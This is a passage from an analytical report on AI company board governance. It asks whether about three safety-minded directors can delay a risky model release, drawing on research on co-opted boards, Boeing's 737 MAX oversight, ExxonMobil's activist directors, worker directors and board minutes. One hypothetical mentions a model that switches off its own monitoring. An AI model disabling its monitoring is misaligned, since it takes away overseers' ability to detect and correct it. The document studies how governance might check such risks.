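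That result depends on treating a launch that is too large as no worse than one that is too small. If the AI system might be dangerous, launching too widely could do far more harm, and directors would have a stronger reason to keep control. The theoretical model still shows why a majority needs information as well as votes. Adding directors may not supply that information, because each outside director studies the company less when others might do it instead.

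Suspicion also weakens a minority's influence. If executives control the board and safety-minded directors always want a smaller launch than the executives do, the executives will discount their vague warnings. A minority is therefore most likely to change votes with evidence that colleagues can check, such as a repeat of the failed test. Three unexplained failures in 200 runs are weaker evidence, because each side can interpret them as it likes.

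### Divided boards and orders that nobody follows

Executives might also make concessions to avoid a split vote, even one they would win. A four-to-three decision could alarm investors or employees if it became public. Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003), in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, modified an earlier experiment by sometimes fining insiders when they failed to reach consensus. The fines appeared to have little effect, but they were small, and a real chief executive has more to lose from open disagreement.

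A divided board can also protect a chief executive. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Deadlock on the Board* (2018), describe a model in which every director thinks a certain candidate would be better than the current chief executive. Some directors are so attached to the candidate that they would block any later attempt to replace that person. The others foresee this and vote against the candidate now, so the current chief executive stays. Donaldson and colleagues add that a chief executive might even favour a new director who gets on badly with the rest of the board. Deadlock is common enough for this to matter. In a survey they cite, 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues in the boardroom.

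Whether executives fear a divided board depends partly on what happens if it cannot decide. Executives who need the board's approval to release a model have a reason to satisfy the safety-minded directors, while those who can release it unless the board stops them may be content to let the directors keep arguing.

Even a majority that wins a vote may not get its way. Directors can order a delay, but they rely on employees to carry it out and on investors to keep funding the company, and shareholders may be able to replace the directors. A majority of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. Blocking a release requires less of employees than dismissing a chief executive does, because they only have to hold the model back rather than work for a successor.

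## The view that appointment, information and outside pressure matter more than numbers

Two companies could each have three safety-minded directors on a board of seven and make opposite decisions about releasing a model that switches off its own monitoring. At the first company, the chief executive picked all three and decides which test results they see, and a founder can replace them at any time. At the second, an outside body appointed them, the engineers report to them directly, and the largest customers would rather wait than buy the model. On this view, those differences matter more than adding a fourth safety-minded director would. The number of such directors may itself depend on who holds power in the company, because a chief executive strong enough to ignore directors is often strong enough to influence who they are.

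### Who chooses the directors

Boards supervise chief executives, but chief executives usually help to fill empty board seats. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, treat this as a bargain between the chief executive and the existing directors. The chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming better than any replacement the board could hire. After several good years, the directors don't want to lose the chief executive, who can hold out for a friendlier candidate when a seat opens, and the resulting board monitors less closely. After bad years, a successor looks more attractive, and the directors can insist on someone tougher.

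If this is right, an AI company's board would find it hardest to recruit safety-minded directors against the chief executive's wishes when the company is doing best, which may also be when its models are most capable.

*CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, 2017) describes a test of the theory on company records from 1918 to 2011, with more than 11,000 changes of chief executive. Boards became less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, especially if the company's early results were good. But the share of independent directors fell by only 0.15 percentage points a year, or about a seventh of one seat over a decade on a board of ten. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, call the effect economically small. A company's starting point mattered much more, and those that began with independent boards still tended to have more independent boards than other companies 30 years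 later.

Formal independence may be the wrong thing to measure, though. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) counts directors as co-opted if they joined after the current chief executive took office. If four of a board's seven directors did so, 57% of the board is co-opted, even if all four pass every test of independence.

In their sample of about 1,500 large and mid-sized US companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of directors were independent on average and 47% were co-opted. The independent share hardly changed during a chief executive's time in office, but the co-opted share rose as new independent directors replaced old ones. That could explain why Graham and his colleagues found such a small effect.

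Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs when the share price does badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two-thirds weaker when 79% of directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined after the chief executive, than when 47% were. The link nearly vanished when every director was co-opted. The increase from 47% to 79% was also associated with 7% more pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. Once they accounted for co-option, the share of independent directors explained little about either the link or the pay. However, independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were associated with tougher monitoring.

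A 2002 change in stock exchange rules, which required companies to have a majority of independent directors, provided a partial test of cause and effect. Companies without a majority mostly added new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive. A rule meant to make boards tougher therefore increased the share of co-opted directors. Using this change, Coles and colleagues again found higher pay where co-option rose, and weaker evidence that dismissal depended less on performance. They had to guess which departures were forced, and treated every departure before the age of 60 as forced.

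These results concern share prices and pay, and a co-opted director may well be safety-minded if the chief executive is. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* also links co-opted directors to more innovation, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. At an AI company, a chief executive with that security might accept a month of lost sales, or might take a bigger risk on the next model. But co-option weakens the board's ability to make the chief executive do something unwelcome, and the directors' own views on risk don't restore that ability if they feel they owe the chief executive their seats.

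### What the chief executive tells the board

A board that the chief executive didn't choose may also learn less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) starts from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. Directors do both better when they know more about the company. The chief executive wants the advice but dislikes losing control of decisions, and better-informed directors are more likely to take control.

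A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the chief executive gains 2 points from good advice and loses 20 from being overruled.

| Board | Chance of overruling if told nothing | Chance of overruling if told everything | Expected cost of telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 10% | 1 point |
| Strict | 15% | 30% | 3 points |

Telling the lenient board everything raises the chance of being overruled by 5 percentage points, so the chief executive loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 point on average. The advice is worth more than that, so the chief executive talks. With the strict board, the chief executive would lose 3 points, which is more than the advice is worth, and so keeps quiet. The strict board still overrules more often than the lenient one, 15% of the time against 10%, but it decides without the facts. It might postpone a harmless release in January and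 then approve the March release because nobody mentioned the three failed runs.

In Harris and Raviv's model, discussed in the last section, executives exaggerate what they want. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive instead withholds information, sharing it only with boards whose independence does not exceed a certain level. Shareholders may therefore do best with a board just friendly enough for the chief executive to share information with it. They may also prefer a strict board that is sometimes uninformed, provided it has a good chance of learning the facts another way.

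That other route is the argument's main weakness when applied to AI companies. A chief executive gains little by hiding the failed runs if a board committee gets reports from the engineers who ran the test, or if an outside tester sends the directors the results. Adams and Ferreira admit that it would be hard to test how much executives tell their boards, so the size of the effect is unknown. Executives do sometimes withhold information, though. One of the Israeli chief executives whose boards forced them out had stopped reporting worsening operating figures.

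### The legal duty to find out

Delaware law gives directors a reason not to depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell them. Under the doctrine from the 1996 Caremark case, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

In *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine to Blue Bell, an ice cream company that had a listeria outbreak in 2015. According to a shareholder's complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no procedure for regular safety reports, and its minutes did not mention repeated positive tests for listeria. Blue Bell replied that it had manuals, outside audits and inspections. The court let the case go ahead because none of these was a system for informing the board.

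*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Zurn, a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, was deciding only whether shareholders could sue, so the facts in the ruling come from their complaint and its supporting documents. According to these sources, aircraft safety rarely came before the board. When the directors approved the new aircraft in 2011, they asked about engines, schedules and contracts, but not whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe. An internal body reviewed safety complaints but had no link to the board.

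After the first crash, which killed 189 people, the chief executive took a week to contact the directors and told them that the fleet was safe. The directors' first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay an investigation, and they did not set aside time for aircraft safety until April, after a second crash had occurred and the US aviation regulator had grounded the fleet. The defendants later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported.

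Boeing is a strong example for the view that information matters more than numbers. Several safety-minded directors could have sat on that board for years without hearing that the new flight software relied on a single sensor. But someone has to set up the system that reports such facts to the board. The directors could have asked, and the complaint suggests that nobody did until it was too late.

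The duty is also narrower than it sounds. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, and Zurn repeats an earlier judge's view that such claims are possibly the hardest to win in corporate law. Directors who receive a full report on the failed runs, discuss it seriously and release the model anyway have probably met the duty. Courts may also apply the duty less strictly to AI, because both rulings relied partly on the fact that food and aircraft had long had safety regulators.

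### Pressure from outside the boardroom

People outside the boardroom can undo a majority's decision, sometimes to the benefit of the minority that lost the vote. Suppose the seven directors vote four to three to release the model on 1 March. If a regulator then forbids the release until the engineers explain the failed runs, the three who lost get what they wanted without persuading any of the other four.

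Regulators can act when a board has not, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX. Employees can also overturn a decision, as OpenAI's did when they revolted against the dismissal of their chief executive, but they need to act together and be hard to replace. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory warned that safety problems there were bad enough to shut down a military operation. According to the complaint against Boeing, his superior replied that the military doesn't have to make a profit. The factory kept running, and the manager retired soon afterwards.

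Customers' influence depends on how much the company needs them. Lion Air, the airline that suffered the first crash, had asked for simulator training for its pilots, but Boeing persuaded it that a computer-based course was enough. A larger customer might be harder to dissuade. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a contract to buy computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. A customer that large could demand safety conditions that no single director could win, but it might just as easily demand faster delivery.

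Investors can weaken a chief executive's hold on the board. In the records Graham describes, boards tended to become less independent the longer a chief executive served, but this tendency disappeared once activist hedge funds had targeted the company. It also disappeared after the rule changes of 2002 and 2003, though long-serving chief executives then became more likely to chair the board as well and may have regained some influence that way. Hedge funds usually want higher returns, so they could use the same power to remove directors who keep postponing releases.

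### Companies where a founder can replace the directors

Some founders don't have to bargain over board seats because they control the shareholder vote. They usually do this with a special class of shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction x of all the shares, and only the founder's shares carry ten votes, the founder's portion of the votes is

10x / (1 + 9x).

Under this formula, a founder who owns more than 1/11 of the company, or just over 9%, has a majority of the votes and can choose the whole board. According to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of its votes, which matches the formula. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a narrow majority of the votes together, though neither has one alone. Anthropic's planned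 share structure, which gives its founders extra votes, borrows from Meta's and SpaceX's, according to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, than Zuckerberg has over Meta. When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, Musk held 85.1% of the votes and 93.6% of the shares that carry ten votes each, investingLive (2026) reported. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the directors and all shareholders elect the rest. Musk has enough votes to decide both elections. He can also remove the directors elected by the ten-vote shares and fill their seats.

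SpaceX's board can't dismiss Elon Musk as chief executive or chair, because only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calls this arrangement "not common". In 2024 Musk said he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, because that would give him influence while leaving others able to overrule him.

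A majority of safety-minded directors may not be enough when a founder controls the company. If most of SpaceX's directors voted to delay an xAI model, they would know that Musk could replace them and that they could not replace him. A founder who was worried about the model could postpone it without any support from the board. In both cases the founder's attitude to risk probably matters more than the number of safety-minded directors.

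Other shareholders have few ways to object. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, complained to SpaceX that its ten-vote shares have no expiry date (CII, 2026). It wants such shares to revert to one vote each within seven years of a company's listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to keep them. Lawsuits like the one against Boeing would also be harder to bring, because SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and has barred anyone with less than 3% of its shares from suing directors on the company's behalf, according to Fortune (2026). The two pension funds that led the Boeing case held about 1.2 million shares, far less than 3% of that company.

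### Why numbers still matter

Where no founder controls the board, the usual reply is that numbers work together with appointment, information and outside pressure. Delaware law lets a single director inspect a company's records, but that helps only a director who knows what to look for. The board needs a majority vote to create a safety committee or require the engineers to report to it every month. Directors with allies can also hold out longer when investors complain.

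The research on co-opted directors partly supports this reply, because it also concerns numbers. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive made up only about a third of the average board. Coles and colleagues point out that such a minority might have had no influence, since boards decide most things by majority, but boards with more of these directors monitored more closely. This suggests that appointment affects which directors should be counted. The study did not look for a threshold, so it doesn't show whether three such directors are enough.

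Suppose a precaution changes what a company does only if the board learns of the danger, votes for the precaution and then makes it last. In the last section's example, a board of seven whose other directors decide independently had a 10% chance of passing the precaution with one safety-minded director, 59% with three and 100% with four. If a precaution that passes has a 50% chance of surviving outside pressure, the overall chance of success is as follows.

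| Safety-minded directors | Board has a 30% chance of learning of the danger | Board has a 90% chance of learning of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 9% | 27% |
| 4 | 15% | 45% |

If a board has three safety-minded directors and poor information, better reporting adds 18 percentage points, while a fourth such director adds only 6. If it has just one, better reporting adds only 3 points, because that director will probably lose the vote anyway. These figures depend on invented probabilities, but the pattern holds whenever a precaution has to pass all three stages, since improving one stage achieves little if another is likely to fail.

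The calculation assumes that adding directors doesn't affect what the board hears, an assumption Adams and Ferreira dispute. Suppose the chief executive said less after a fourth safety-minded director joined, and the board's chance of learning of the danger fell from 30% to 10%. The board would then have a safety-minded majority, but its overall chance of stopping a dangerous release would fall from 9% to 5%. It could avoid this by having the engineers report to it directly before the new director joins.

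## Whether findings about women directors apply to directors chosen for their views

The figure of three rests on studies of women directors. A woman who joins a board may want the same products and profits as the men around her, so her colleagues lose nothing by listening to her. A safety-minded director would sometimes want the company to give up money. The figure applies to an AI company only if three directors with an unwelcome aim gain influence in the way that three women seem to.

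### When views define the minority

Colleagues can see that a director is a woman but not what she thinks about AI risk. A safety-minded director who joined for her knowledge of accounting could attend for a year without anyone treating her as the representative of a cause, which would spare her much of the pressure that Kanter's tokens felt. But safety-minded directors may also fail to recognise one another, in which case having more of them would not help.

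The women directors whom Kramer and colleagues interviewed gained from disagreeing openly with one another, but this works badly for a minority defined by a shared opinion. If three safety-minded directors disagree about whether to delay a release, their colleagues will see them as individuals, but the three will no longer all vote to delay. If they always agree, they keep all three votes but look like a faction. Women directors don't face this tradeoff because their minority status doesn't depend on agreeing with one another.

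A minority with its own aims also becomes more threatening as it grows. On a board of seven, a third safety-minded director puts the group one vote short of a majority. The chief executive then has a good reason to talk to the other four directors before each meeting and to oppose the next candidate who worries about risk. A third woman does not pose this threat unless the women share a goal that the men oppose.

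Still, much of what held lone women back had little to do with their sex. Any lone director may need someone to second a question about the three failed runs, or to share the embarrassment if an objection proves wrong. Allies can also divide the work, with one reading the test report while another talks to the engineers. A board might find it harder to dismiss an engineer, a lawyer and a former regulator who are worried for different reasons.

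If the findings transfer in full, minorities with their own aims or expertise should start to change decisions once they hold about a third of the seats, even when the majority has to give up something significant. If only the benefits of having allies transfer, such minorities should get information and minor concessions, but lose when the majority would have to make a significant sacrifice.

### Workers on German and Finnish boards

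Worker directors are a good test because they want higher pay, which shareholders don't, since it comes at least partly out of profits. From 1952, German stock corporations, except some family-owned ones, had to give workers at least a third of supervisory board seats. A reform then abolished the requirement for corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 with 500 or fewer employees, but kept it for older ones. The date was set in a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

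*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after. Because the law determined which corporations had worker directors, the comparison largely avoids the common-cause problem that affects most research on women directors.

Finland gave workers a weaker right in 1991. In firms with at least 150 employees, workers and managers could negotiate any form of representation. If they could not agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on either the board or the management group, whichever the firm chose. In the early years most representatives sat on the management group, where they almost never had a vote. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the law.

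| | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of seats | At least a third | 20% by default |
| Votes | Yes | Often none |
| Pay | No detectable effect | About 2% higher, barely distinguishable from chance |
| Output per worker | 2 to 8% higher, if anything | About 7% higher |
| Workers leaving | No detectable effect | Two percentage points fewer lost their jobs each year, a fall of 14% |

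In Germany, holding a third of the board seats got workers little, if any, of the higher pay they most obviously wanted. Jäger and colleagues could rule out a rise of more than about 4% in what a company paid comparable workers. Workers also did not receive a larger share of what the company produced. By contrast, American union members typically earn 10 to 20% more than other workers, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026).

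Jäger and colleagues' explanation is close to the view that only votes count. Shareholders' representatives always keep the majority, and even theories that give a minority some real influence limit it to matters owners consider unimportant. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, but the chair, who is generally on the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Most supervisory board decisions are reportedly unanimous, which could mean that workers persuade their colleagues beforehand or that they don't contest votes they would lose.

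An older result fits the same explanation. In 1951 Germany gave workers full parity on the boards of large coal, iron and steel companies. A 1981 study cited by Jäger and colleagues found that wages in those industries rose by 6% relative to other industries. But the study relied on industry averages, so something else that affected coal and steel in those years could explain the difference.

Wages are an imperfect test because supervisory boards don't set them directly, although they often help decide whether a company signs up to a collective pay agreement. Worker directors also owe their legal duty to the company rather than to their fellow workers. At many companies, a third of the seats may have meant only one worker director, since the smallest board that German law allows has three members and fewer than 7% of the corporations founded after the reform reached 500 employees. The German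 reform is therefore a reasonable test of a 30% threshold, but a poor test of the claim that a minority needs three members.

Finnish workers had less formal power but seem to have changed more. When Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 representatives in 2020, fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions. One said in an interview that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". But representatives named avoiding layoffs as one of their main goals, and layoffs fell. Harju and colleagues think better information may explain the fall. Workers who can see that orders have collapsed may accept savings other than layoffs, and managers who hear from the factory floor may find such savings.

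This counts against the strictest form of the majority view, since representatives who mostly had no vote appear to have changed an important decision. But they may not have overruled anyone. Output per worker rose and profit margins did not change, so keeping the workers may have suited the owners too. The law also took effect during a severe recession, when unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%, and representatives may have less effect on layoffs in ordinary years.

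Unions and the law guaranteed worker representatives their seats on German and Finnish boards, but no outside body could overturn a board's decision on the workers' behalf. VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare, and firm performance* describes a Norwegian study that also found little or no effect on wages. Large French companies had to admit worker directors from 2015, and Jäger and Schoefer cite similar results there, even though French managers and unions get on much worse than German ones.

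### Three activist directors at ExxonMobil

Worker directors get their seats by law, while activist directors get theirs because an investor has persuaded other shareholders that the company is on the wrong course. Activist directors therefore join the board with proof that they have support outside the boardroom.

Directors chosen for their views can make a large difference. In *Activist Directors*, Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2014) identified 824 directors whom US companies appointed in response to activists' demands. These companies went on to sell more businesses, make fewer acquisitions, pay out more cash and replace their chief executives more often. The effects were generally larger than at companies where activists campaigned but won no seat. However, activist hedge funds usually ask for things that make money for every shareholder, while a safety-minded director may ask for things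 that cost shareholders money.

The best-known attempt to use the same method for a different purpose was at the oil company ExxonMobil in 2021. The hedge fund Engine No. 1 nominated four candidates, arguing that the company was neglecting both climate change and its finances. The fund held 0.02% of the shares, according to RTTNews' *Engine No. 1 Members Win 2 Board of Director Chairs at Exxon*. Management campaigned against the candidates until the day of the vote, but three won, taking 25% of the twelve board seats. Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021) attributes the result largely to big shareholders such as BlackRock and State Street, and partly to several years of uneven profits.

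Argus Media's *ExxonMobil loses third board seat to activist* describes Gregory Goff as a veteran of the refining industry, Kaisa Hietala as an expert on renewables and Alexander Karsner as a former US assistant secretary of energy, so the three were not all climate campaigners. It is hard to tell how many of them would have accepted lower profits to reduce emissions, and equally hard to tell how many safety-minded directors at an AI company would accept lower profits for safety.

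They had potential allies. Jeff Ubben, an activist investor, had joined in March 2021, and with him newcomers held a third of the seats. Susan Avery, a climate scientist, had been a director since 2017 and later chaired the committee on environment and safety. She left in 2024, having achieved little according to ExxonKnews' *Climate scientist leaves ExxonMobil's board with little to show for it* (2024), which comes from a group that campaigns against the company.

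By October 2021, directors on the new board had raised concerns about two large projects, a $30 billion gas development in Mozambique and another in Vietnam, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hart Energy's *Exxon Mobil Debates Dropping Several Major Oil and Gas Projects*. But local disputes and high costs had already stalled both for a long time, Energy Voice noted, and in December 2025 the company still listed Mozambique among its coming projects.

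Emissions targets are the change that the directors are most likely to have caused. Andrew Logan of Ceres, an environmental investor network, told Sustainable Investor that the shake-up had a material effect on a company that had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target. But Morningstar's *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats* noted at the time of the vote that ExxonMobil had already begun to introduce targets.

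The targets ExxonMobil adopted for 2030 also require less change than they might seem to. ExxonMobil (2025) expected to meet all of them in 2026, four years early. They limit emissions relative to output, and a company that cuts its emissions per barrel by 20% while pumping 30% more oil still emits 4% more in total. The targets also exclude what customers emit when they burn the fuel.

When cutting emissions would have meant giving up profitable oil, ExxonMobil expanded production instead. In May 2024 it completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled its production in the Permian Basin in Texas. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) reported that the three directors offered no resistance, though outsiders would not necessarily know if they had objected in private. The company's December 2025 plan would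 raise total output to 5.5 million barrels a day by 2030. Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025) reported that the plan also cut planned low-carbon spending from $30 billion to $20 billion, which the chief executive attributed to weak customer demand and less helpful government policies.

No public record shows ExxonMobil's board giving up a profitable project at the three directors' urging, though without them the company might have expanded faster or spent even less on low-carbon projects.

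Their outside support also weakened. Oil prices rose sharply after the vote, which made expansion more attractive to the shareholders who had elected them. At the company's 2024 meeting, Goff and Hietala each won more than 96% of the vote, according to PRI's *Board member vote at ExxonMobil*, but by then they were management's candidates. Goff resigned that October, after taking charge of a company that was buying oil refineries (Bloomberg Law, *Exxon’s Greg Goff Quits Board After Joining Elliott-Backed Amber*, 2024). Hietala and Karsner were still two of the twelve candidates (17%) in ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026).

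ExxonMobil has made a repeat less likely. In January 2024 it sued shareholders who had proposed faster emissions cuts, and it kept the case going after they withdrew the proposal. It now lets small investors sign up to have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends. Critics call this "robo-voting" in a proposal reproduced in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*. In 2026 the company won approval to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. It told shareholders that Texas law offers protection against abusive lawsuits.

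### Risk specialists at banks and at Boeing

Directors chosen for their expertise should meet less hostility than workers or activists, because everyone on the board can use what they know. Banks are the most encouraging case. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large US banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a senior chief risk officer who was well paid compared with the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included at least one independent director with experience in finance.

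During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had high scores beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher returns and less "tail risk", the danger of rare but very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found a similar pattern over the whole period from 1995 to 2010.

Their score does not test for a critical mass, since one experienced director on the committee was enough to earn that part of it. Most of the score depended on a bank executive whose job was to find out about risks. Bank regulators, who can restrict a bank's business, also supported anyone who urged caution. US law later required large banks to have a risk committee with at least one risk management expert.

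The study measured losses rather than decisions, so it can't show that a risk committee ever stopped a loan the chief executive wanted to make. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and also lend carefully, without one causing the other. Shareholders lose money when a bank's loans go bad, which gives the whole board a reason to listen to the specialists. Directors of an AI company have less reason to listen if most of the harm would fall on other people.

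Boeing added a safety committee to its board in August 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. Its first three members, about a quarter of the board, were a retired admiral, the head of a power company and Lawrence Kellner, a former airline chief executive. All three had been directors since before the crashes. Kellner had joined in 2011, and he chaired the board from December 2019 until March 2024. The committee's members were therefore not outsiders struggling to be heard, and the grounding of the aircraft gave regulators, airlines and investors strong reasons to support them.

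Some decisions did change in 2019. On the recommendation of an earlier, temporary panel of directors, Boeing created a single organisation to oversee product safety and had its engineers report to the chief engineer rather than to the managers of each business. These changes addressed but did not solve the problem of safety complaints never reaching the board. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the US aviation regulator found that senior managers and other employees still saw Boeing's safety culture very differently.

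A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of an almost new 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. US accident investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The regulator then limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month.

The committee may have prevented other accidents, so one accident doesn't prove that it achieved nothing. But a regulator had to limit production until the factories improved, which is the kind of costly precaution that a safety committee might be expected to demand. Boeing's committee had three members and the chair's support, and 346 people had already died, so it is hard to argue that the problem was the lack of a fourth member.

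### How much of the figure survives

None of these cases can show where a threshold lies. The German reform allows a comparison between boards with no worker directors and boards where they held a third of the seats, so it cannot show what would have happened at 15% or 45%. ExxonMobil and Boeing are single companies. The cases are more useful for testing whether a minority of about a quarter or a third can change a decision that the majority wants to keep, and they give little sign that it can.

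Supporters of critical mass could fairly object that these cases don't refute the idea, because none of the minorities clearly consisted of three like-minded people with 30% of the seats. Many German worker directors probably sat alone, and Goff may never have wanted ExxonMobil to pump less oil. But the same problem would often arise at AI companies, where only one or two of three seemingly safety-minded directors may favor caution once it becomes expensive.

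The figure of three is more reliable as a guide to who gets heard. Directors need allies for reasons unrelated to sex, and Schwartz-Ziv's minutes suggest that three are more active than two. But three is not a minimum. Finnish workers got results with a fifth of the seats or fewer, often without votes, and the banks' scores required only one experienced director on the committee. In both cases the minority had access to information, and acting on it could save the company money as well as protect other people.

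The 30% share is harder to defend than the number three. It was tentative even for women, and no evidence about worker or activist directors points to the same percentage. It also falls between two and three directors on a board of seven, and between three and four on a board of twelve, so neither board could match it exactly.

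## How often boards overrule executives

Ordinary boards almost never vote against what a chief executive proposes. In board minutes from eleven Israeli companies, directors did so, at least partly, in 2.5% of decisions, and directors at large South Korean companies do so even less often. An AI company whose board has never stopped a release is therefore not unusual. But vote counts can't show whether its directors are deferring to the executives or the executives are dropping proposals the directors would reject.

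### A year of Israeli minutes

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied 4,758 pages of minutes, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Boards in these minutes were more active when three women attended. The minutes record what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, where directors made 1,422 decisions and heard 1,037 updates that needed no decision.

| What directors did | Average across companies | Lowest and highest company |
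|---|---|---|
| Rejected a proposal, wholly or partly | 2.5% of decisions | 0% and 7.9% |
| Voted without being unanimous | 3.3% of decisions | 0% and 18.8% |
| Received more than one option | 1.0% of decisions | 0% and 4.6% |
| Asked for more information | 8.0% of all items | 1.0% and 21.1% |
| Took a minor initiative | 4.7% of all items | 0% and 10.9% |
| Took a major initiative | 3.4% of all items | 0% and 7.7% |

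Some accounts of the study give different numbers. One summary mentions nine companies, but the study covered eleven, nine of which the state owned outright. The abstract of the 2011 working paper gives 3.3% as how often boards disagreed with the chief executive, but that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The abstract of Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's 2013 journal version gives 2.5%.

That 2.5% amounts to about 35 decisions, and the board rejected the proposal outright in only about a dozen of them. Directors went against the chief executive most often on finance and personnel, at 4.5% of decisions. On business issues, the category closest to releasing an AI model, they did so in 1% of decisions, or about two out of 192. Two-thirds of business matters reached the board as updates, so they never came to a vote.

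Directors also could only accept or reject a single proposal in 99% of decisions. If an AI company's chief executive proposes a full release, directors who would prefer a limited one have to design it themselves. Even when directors have a choice, they may not make it. One Israeli board had to pick between two sets of assumptions that would dramatically change the company's accounts. The directors refused and told the people involved to agree among themselves, then decided several months later because they had no alternative.

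Boards look more active if one counts meetings instead of individual items. In 63% of meetings, directors asked for information, took an initiative or voted against the chief executive at least once. But they did so on only 19% of items, and the average meeting covered six. If those items had been spread randomly across meetings, about 73% of meetings would have included at least one, so the 63% figure is consistent with boards leaving most matters alone. Some of the initiatives were also modest, including one that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classed as major, a new policy on which employees should get a company car.

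However, the 2.5% figure misses some decisions that boards changed. Two of the chief executives asked for approval of expensive early retirement plans. One board approved almost immediately, after hearing the total cost but not the assumptions behind it. The other received detailed costs, asked who would be eligible and whom the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at its next meeting. Both votes count as agreement with the chief executive, but the second board delayed the plan, which was a small case of overruling if its chief executive did not want the delay.

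Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that the odds of a vote against the chief executive were about four times as high in a committee as on the full board, after adjusting for the number and background of the directors present. Committees spent more of their time on matters such as audits and contracts, which may explain part of the gap. They may also have dealt with objections before a proposal reached the full board. An AI company's board could approve every release it voted on because a safety committee had already sent the doubtful ones back.

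Larger boards also disagreed more. Each additional director at a meeting raised the likelihood of a vote against the chief executive by about 20%. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest this may be because a chief executive finds it harder to win over a large board beforehand. Adding seats to an AI company's board would shrink the share held by safety-minded directors, but it might also make it harder for executives to arrange the outcome in advance.

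### How far state ownership limits the lesson

The ministers who choose directors for these Israeli companies do not base reappointments on company performance, and directors earn only a small fee for each meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake, as at most private companies, to be more active.

Other features of state ownership should have made disagreement easier. The chief executive did not appoint the directors and could not sit on the board, though he attended nearly every meeting. At an AI company, the chief executive usually has a vote and often a say in choosing the other directors, so it is unclear whether the Israeli figures are too low or too high as a guide to AI companies.

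Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach defend the comparison by noting that the law requires these companies to operate on business considerations, and that interviews with directors of listed American companies also showed a reluctance to confront the chief executive. Still, the data cover one year at eleven companies in a small country.

### Recorded votes in South Korea

South Korean companies disclose how their directors voted, so researchers can count disagreements at many more companies, though they can't read the discussions. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates*, published in June 2026, examined 2,929 agenda items from the previous year. Boards rejected or postponed eight of them and approved another nine after outside directors suggested changes. These 17 items were 0.6% of the total, about a quarter of the Israeli rate.

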